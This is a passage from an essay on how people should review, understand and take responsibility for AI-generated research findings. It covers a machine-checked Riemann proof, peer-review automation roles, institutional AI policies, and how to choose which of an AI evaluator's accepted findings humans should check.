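Heidari and Mohseni propose a way to use correct results without pretending that anyone understands them. They separate findings that are only verified from findings that members of the community also understand, which means they can explain, defend and contest them. Understanding a theorem includes being able to identify the key ideas, reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems. A mathematician can confirm every line of a proof without seeing why the whole argument works, so she may meet none of these conditions.

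They expect people to understand a smaller share of verified findings as AI speeds up, and suggest four rules for managing this decline. The Riemann proof is a good test of these rules.

The labelling rule requires a paper to state whether any human can explain why its result holds. For the Riemann proof in November 2026, the answer was "partly". Alpöge could trace the argument to one that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler, related problem, and could point to a surprising suggestion from Claude for adapting it. But he had not mastered the surrounding mathematics. A useful label would therefore need to specify which parts people can explain.

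Under the dependence rule, anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands has to disclose that. This would affect a lot of number theory, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof removes that assumption, so the theorems are now as certain as the proof, but each would need a note that it rests on an argument people cannot yet follow. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the quasi-Riemann result. Once reviewers have confirmed OpenAI's proof of that result, authors could often cite it instead and drop the note.

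Under the third rule, explaining a verified result counts as research, which funders should pay for and universities should credit. Some of this work has started. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo circulated a draft explanation of the Riemann proof within two days, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify his argument greatly. Their simplifications may contribute more to understanding than the original proof did, but they will find it hard to build careers on this work if universities reward only new theorems.

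Under the priority rule, a result comes first if its failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, if many other findings depend on it, or if it bears on what people should pursue. The Riemann proof qualifies because so many other findings depend on it. Most of OpenAI's 372 groups of results probably don't qualify, and could stay unexplained for years without much harm.

The quasi-Riemann result shows that these two categories are incomplete. In October experts could explain much of the argument but had not finished checking it. Heidari and Mohseni count only verified findings as understood, so the result fit neither category. A month later, the Riemann proof also verified the quasi-Riemann claim, because if every important zero has a real part of 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians now know that the claim is true from a proof they can't yet follow. The proof they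 can follow might still contain a mistake, so labels should apply to arguments as well as to claims.

Mathematicians can also understand a theorem decades before a machine checks its proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s. Buzzard, who has led a project to formalise the same theorem since 2024, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It made a well-understood theorem more certain but did not improve people's understanding of it.

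Sometimes checking a proof does help people understand it. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it without fully understanding the proof. The team also simplified the proof, and Scholze said Lean helped find a path through the "thick jungle" of the argument. But people did that work slowly and by hand. If an AI system formalises the same proof overnight, they may learn that it is correct without understanding it any better.

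### What a correct proof leaves for people to do

A machine-checked proof needs almost no further independent checking. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong with the Riemann proof was approximately zero. A referee who spent a year reading the code would be much less reliable than the programs that have already checked it. Human review would improve accuracy only by vetting the formal statement.

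The check also makes it easier to answer for a proof. If a colleague doubts that Alpöge's argument is correct, he can invite her to run the code. But she might ask whether he has credited everyone whose ideas Claude used, or why the argument works. Lean can't help with either question, so he would need to study the proof.

Formal verification mostly helps authors who want a fair hearing. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love it most for letting them work with people they have never met. An unknown mathematician with a complete formal proof doesn't need a famous referee to believe her. Formal verification helps less when the work is unfinished. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of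 the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and that mathematicians are still working through it. Masullo himself says the draft has a number of problems. It may still contain good ideas, and he needs readers who will try to see what he was attempting.

Of the reasons for human review, understanding is the one the check most obviously fails to satisfy, followed closely by collective self-determination. No proof can settle which problems mathematicians should study next, or when the community should treat a question as closed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.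 Two years is far too long if acceptance means only confidence that the proof is correct, but more sensible if mathematicians need the time to find out what the proof contains.

### Sciences that have no proof checker

Most sciences have nothing like Lean's kernel. A program can check that a trial's conclusions follow from its data, but not that the nurses gave patients the right doses. Verifying that a blood-pressure drug slows kidney disease means repeating the trial, which takes years and gives a much weaker guarantee than Lean does. At the usual 5% cut-off, a drug with no effect would still appear to have an effect in 1 out of 20 trials, and repeating a trial with the same design would not expose a flaw in that design.

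The argument for a human check on accuracy is therefore much stronger in medicine than in mathematics. Even if a journal stopped using human referees for machine-checked proofs, it would have no reason to stop using them for clinical trials. Some fields, such as software verification, fall in between. Lean's developers originally meant it to check that software works as intended, and engineers who use it that way face the student's problem with "even". An insulin pump's software might meet its formal specification and still harm a patient because nobody thought to rule out a particular overdose.

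Verifying a result differs from understanding it in every science. Even someone who is certain that a drug works may not know why. But understanding has a more practical use in medicine than in mathematics. A drug that works in adults may harm newborns, and a doctor who knows how the drug works is more likely to foresee that. A theorem has no such exceptions. The main practical reason to understand a proof is that its ideas lead to further theorems. If AI systems can find those theorems too, the main remaining argument for human understanding in mathematics will be Thurston's view that understanding is the purpose of mathematics.

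## What each argument requires people to do

The five grounds support more specific duties than a general rule that a human must review AI-generated knowledge. That rule alone gives very little guidance to a mathematician checking the formal statement of a theorem or a town council voting on how much risk to accept from a solvent. Both are reviewing AI-generated knowledge, but neither could do the other's job.

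| Ground | Act reserved for people | Every finding or a sample? | Is AI assistance compatible? | Does it lapse under the strong assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Judging whether a finding is correct, without relying on the systems being tested | Every finding while this removes enough errors, then a random sample | Yes, unless the reviewer sees the AI verdict first or her tools share its blind spots | Yes, once people have confirmed that AI is reliable |
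| Understanding | Explaining and contesting findings, and teaching others to do so | A sample, chosen for importance | Yes, if people can later manage without it | No |
| Responsibility | Giving reasons for relying on a finding, with the power to refuse it | Every finding that could do serious harm if people act on it | Yes, if the person examines the evidence herself | No, unless AI systems could also answer for their claims |
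| Dignity | Hearing an author's reasons | Every rejected human author who asks | Yes, AI can make the first decision | No, unless authors could also hold AI to its position |
| Self-determination | Choosing questions and standards of evidence, and deciding what findings mean for people's lives | The standards, and any cases they don't settle | Yes, AI can propose standards and apply them | No |

The independent check involves two jobs. One is to remove errors, which requires a person to look at each finding she might correct until she no longer improves the results. The other is to learn how often the AI evaluator is wrong. She can do this by looking at a random sample, but she has to keep doing it for as long as developers keep changing the systems.

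The duty to understand falls on the whole field, so its members can share the work. AI can teach them, but testing whether they have learned means having them work without it. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that doctoral students defend their methods aloud, run an analysis in front of their examiners and criticise a paper they have never seen. They also suggest that trainees do the skill-building parts of research without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent, however many attempts that takes.

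The argument from responsibility requires the most case-by-case review, though only of findings that people will act on, because a specialist can't justify a newborn's dose by pointing to a sample of other doses. The argument from dignity applies to human authors who think a journal has misjudged them, and the wider wish to think for oneself leaves people free to choose what to examine. Self-determination mostly requires people to decide on rules, so a council that sets a threshold of 10% has done most of its duty before any finding arrives.

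### Three ways to divide the work

Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for deciding which research tasks to give to AI. The first part, human understanding, allows researchers to delegate a task only if people in their field can still understand the results for themselves, defend or challenge them, and keep the skills needed to do so. The second part, human direction, leaves judgments about which questions matter and what findings mean for human purposes to people who can be held accountable.

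Authors would delegate most in validation, when they check that their own results reproduce. An AI system can generate thousands of test cases or trace every quotation to its source. It can also correct a mislabelled axis on its own. But if it finds an error that changes the result, the authors have to understand what went wrong and why the correction is right, or they can no longer defend their paper.

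Interpretation is different, because researchers who repeat an AI system's account of what their kidney trial means have only its testimony to rely on. Heidari and Mohseni want a named author to answer for each conclusion. They also advise authors to form their own interpretation before asking for the AI's, since the first one people see tends to anchor their thinking. This is only advice because nobody can check whether authors followed it, but colleagues can check whether the authors can defend the conclusion without AI.

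Heidari and Mohseni recommend that in peer review, a human reviewer evaluate the central argument while AI does mechanical checks. They would also let AI replicate published studies, but want criticism after publication to come from humans. These recommendations are stricter than the test requires. A field might remain able to contest its findings if specialists closely examined a fifth of its papers and AI evaluated the rest. Heidari and Mohseni call their recommendations defaults that each field can adapt, yet they also want human judgment to be mandatory for all work entering the scientific record. Making it mandatory for all work would need a further argument, and the argument from responsibility would cover only some papers.

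*AI and authorship* (Branas and Levine, 2026) allows authors to use AI to generate hypotheses, help choose methods, write code, analyse data and test whether results reproduce. It requires authors themselves to devise the original research question, assess the quality of the data, identify the study's limitations and draw the final conclusions. Branas and Levine think that merely approving what a machine has done is not enough.

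This could exclude many of the 1,000 findings before anyone read them. If an AI system chose to study whether a blood-pressure drug slows kidney disease, the finding would break the rule even if it were true and useful. Heidari and Mohseni would accept a question that AI had proposed, as long as a named researcher could have rejected it and could say why she didn't. The line Branas and Levine draw is also hard to apply, because it allows an AI system to suggest the hypothesis that the drug protects the kidney but not to raise the question of whether it does.

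One of their reasons is that AI models recycle what they learned in training, so research that starts with questions from AI could become more and more derivative. Another is that science corrects itself through independent efforts, which would become more alike if everyone used similar systems. Both are good reasons for caution now. But Claude's surprising suggestion for the Riemann proof shows that a model trained on old work can still produce new ideas, and developers might build systems that differ more. Their argument that people must be accountable for research would still hold if AI systems became more original and varied.

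In Google's proposal on how much authority AI should have in peer review, Jayaram and colleagues describe four roles, modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Role | What AI does | What people do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool for authors | Finds errors before submission | Write, review and decide | Removing obvious faults can make weak papers look strong |
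| 2. Tool for reviewers | Points out flaws and drafts reviews | Take full responsibility for each review | Reviewers have to check the AI's criticisms as well as the paper |
| 3. Supporting reviewer | Writes a separate review | Weigh the reviews and decide | Invented criticisms may affect decisions |
| 4. Total automation | Reviews and decides | Nothing in individual decisions | Opinions may become less diverse |

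An AI system in the third role assesses only objective matters, such as whether a proof is valid. In an intermediate role, 3.5, it also gives a rating or a recommendation. Jayaram and colleagues think their tool is ready for the first two roles and expect a gradual move to the third.

The third role covers very different arrangements. If two of a paper's four reviewers are people, they can still check it independently. In the most extreme version, AI writes all the reviews and a senior human decides after reading only those. She has the authority to reject the paper, but much like the person who signs 1,000 findings in a day, she cannot check the AI reviewers' work or explain why the paper's claims are sound.

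The fourth role may be easier to defend than it looks. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a repository that holds only papers an AI agent has vetted through several rounds of criticism and reply. It would rank above ordinary preprints, which are posted without review, and below journals that use human reviewers. Readers who knew this could treat its contents as checked but not necessarily understood, and people could choose which papers to study. It would be dangerous if hospitals started to act on papers that nobody had chosen to study.

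### The rules reviewers work under

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (fourth edition, October 2026) are not binding. They start from the principle that AI doesn't change what responsible research requires. Researchers and their institutions remain accountable and must disclose their use of AI, and confidentiality is "non-negotiable". The Commission describes this edition as its most comprehensive update so far, with new guidance on AI agents and more detail on peer review and the evaluation of funding proposals.

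In the third edition, published in May 2026, the European Commission advised researchers not to use generative AI substantially in either activity. A reviewer could use it to look up background information or clarify a concept, but not to assess the paper, draft the report or even help her understand the paper's main elements. Funders could use AI to improve their internal processes, but not to evaluate the scientific content of projects. The Commission's reasons were that invented claims and bias could lead to unfair assessments, and that an AI system might absorb unpublished work. It had given the same advice in April 2025.

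In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Its main reason was confidentiality, since reviewers cannot know where an AI tool will send or store an application.

Conferences have been more willing to experiment. ICML had two policies for reviewers in 2026. The stricter one banned language models altogether, and the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers, which the Commission's May guidelines counted as substantial use. AAAI added a labelled AI review without a score, which closely matches Google's third role.

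Confidentiality and fairness are good reasons to restrict AI, but neither requires a human reviewer in the long run. A university could run an AI system on its own computers, as the Commission's May guidelines recommend for sensitive data, and developers could reduce bias and invented claims. Of the reasons these institutions give, only accountability would still require a person if AI became private, fair and accurate.

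The rules are also hard to enforce. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, in violation of the conference's policies. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and so benefits from high estimates. Such software also makes mistakes, but a similar share of ICML reviewers admitted breaking a ban.

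If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were distributed at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one AI-written review, and about 20% two or more. An editor who thought she had four independent human opinions might have had two from people and two from the same model. Labelling the AI reviews would have helped her, because she could then have allowed for their shared blind spots.

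*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that a norm can be right even when it is hard to enforce. It gives the example of ghost authors, whose names are left off papers they wrote. Journals could rarely detect them, but the practice was still unacceptable. The point holds for responsibility, since a reviewer who secretly hands her work to AI still owes the editor an explanation. The point is less helpful for the independent check, because a check improves accuracy only if somebody carries it out.

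Heidari and Mohseni propose basing rules on what people can observe. An editor can't see whether a reviewer used AI, but she can ask the reviewer to explain the recommendation. A conference could call a random 2% of its reviewers for ten minutes and ask each one what the paper's main argument was and where it was weakest. Some reviewers would prepare with AI, but those who could answer follow-up questions would at least have understood the paper.

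### Choosing 50 findings out of 1,000

Suppose an AI evaluator has accepted 946 of the 1,000 findings, including 46 false ones, and people have time to examine only 50. Which 50 should they choose?

To measure the evaluator's reliability, reviewers should check a random sample of the findings it accepted. On average, the sample would contain two or three false findings. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would have a 48% chance of noticing none, and might wrongly conclude that the evaluator was nearly perfect. If they instead repeated the experiments, and so caught every error, that chance would fall to about 8%.

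To remove as many errors as possible, reviewers should check the kinds of findings that the evaluator judges least reliably. For example, they might suspect that its blind spot concerns children. If all 40 of the blind-spot errors are among 200 accepted findings about children, then 50 findings chosen from that group would include about 10 false ones to catch. But reviewing those 50 would tell them almost nothing about the other 746 accepted findings. So even people who care only about accuracy have to choose between removing errors and measuring how reliable the evaluator is.

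People who care most about understanding would choose findings that many other findings build on, such as a new account of how kidneys repair themselves. They might examine only 10, because understanding a finding takes much longer than checking it. People who care most about responsibility should choose the findings that doctors are about to use. If there were 120 of these, 70 would have to wait for review. Waiting harms patients, as discussed in the argument about delay, but nobody has to answer for the use of a finding until someone uses it.

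The argument from self-determination might require few of the 50 places, because the public could vote on thresholds and save individual review for findings that would change many people's lives or that fall between two reasonable thresholds. The argument from dignity would require none, since no human wrote these findings. People could still ask for a few places to investigate whatever made them curious.

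The main conflict is therefore between the arguments from accuracy, understanding and responsibility, which favour reviewing different findings. A dose for newborns that has passed three large trials is very likely to be right, so reviewing it is unlikely to uncover an error, but a doctor still needs reasons to give the parents. A strange result about a rare protein may well be wrong, but no patient will be harmed if it stays in the record for a year. The account of kidney repair could be safe and correct and still deserve the most attention, because so much research depends on it.

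Heidari and Mohseni don't say whether high stakes should outweigh many dependants, so their priority rule doesn't settle the conflict. The rule also leaves out the random sample, and without one nobody would discover that the evaluator was failing on findings that looked unimportant.

The field could reasonably reserve 15 places for the random sample, 25 for findings that people are about to use and 10 for findings that others depend on. After 20 similar batches, it would have examined 300 random findings, enough for a useful estimate of the error rate if the systems hadn't changed and the checks were thorough. Fixing the random share in advance matters more than the exact numbers, because some urgent finding will always seem to deserve the place more.

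### Skipping understanding in an emergency

Heidari and Mohseni allow one exception to the first part of their test. Doctors don't need it to use a treatment that works before anyone can explain it, as long as the record labels it correctly. The exception is for cases where the research itself should skip the work of understanding, with AI doing all the investigation and interpretation because a faster result would save many lives. It has four conditions:

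- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, agree to the suspension through a democratic process.
- They disclose the suspension.
- The results get priority for later work on understanding them.

The second part of the test still applies. For example, an AI system could interpret the data from a vaccine trial, but accountable people would choose which disease to target and decide what to do with the vaccine.

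The first condition is vague. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if the size of the problem were enough, cancer researchers could claim a permanent exception. A better test is how many lives people would save by skipping the work of understanding. In the earlier example of a cure, a six-month delay led to about 5,000 deaths, but a two-week delay would lead to only about 400. Someone would also have to show that the work of understanding caused the delay, rather than the time needed to recruit patients or manufacture the drug.

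The second condition rules out most of those who might want to invoke the exception. An AI company has a commercial interest in speed, and a journal editor has no authority to speak for patients. A patients' group has a strong claim to be heard, but it doesn't represent those who might later suffer from a treatment that nobody understands. The clearest candidate is an elected legislature, or a health minister using powers that the legislature has granted and can withdraw. In a pandemic, no single government represents everyone affected, so each could authorise research and treatment only in its own territory.

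Democratic decisions take time, which an emergency may not allow. Legislatures could decide in advance what counts as an exceptional case, who may declare one and how others can challenge the declaration. They should also set an expiry date for any suspension, which the four conditions do not include. Otherwise a suspension meant for one outbreak could last for years, while the researchers who knew how to do the work themselves retired.

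Under a legitimate suspension, researchers could go without knowing why a vaccine works, for example, but they would still need evidence from outside the AI system that it does. The argument for skipping that check too would require people to have already confirmed that the AI is reliable on that kind of problem.

### Limiting submissions

People can keep reviewing only if the number of papers stays within what reviewers can handle. Suppose each paper needs three reviews and each researcher can write six careful ones a year. The field can then review two papers per researcher per year, with each co-authored paper divided among its authors in the count. A larger number of papers leads to hurried reviews, longer waits or reviews that AI has secretly written.

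Heidari and Mohseni accept that human review will require limits on how many papers each author may submit. Funders face the same problem with grant applications. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after noticing that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, a few of which may have been written with AI.

A limit on submissions serves some of the reasons for human review at the expense of others. Reviewers have time to understand each paper and answer for their recommendations, but an author with a third good paper cannot have it reviewed that year. Limits can also be unfair. A laboratory with 40 members has far more submissions to share than a researcher who works alone, and a student may be unable to submit her first paper because her supervisor has used up his allowance.

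Heidari and Mohseni would also reduce the reward for submitting so much. They want universities to judge researchers on a few works that the researchers choose, so that a tenth paper would do little for anyone's career. This would be fairer than a strict limit, but it would take longer because thousands of hiring committees would have to change their habits.

Neither measure would slow an AI company that publishes hundreds of results on its own website. Heidari and Mohseni point out that such companies are not bound by scientific norms the way researchers are, and they object to releasing results faster than the community can examine them. Journals could still protect reviewers' time by sending those results to a separate repository, where AI would vet them, and assigning human reviewers only when someone wanted to act on a result or build on it. This would limit the number of findings people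 rely on without limiting how many AI systems produce.
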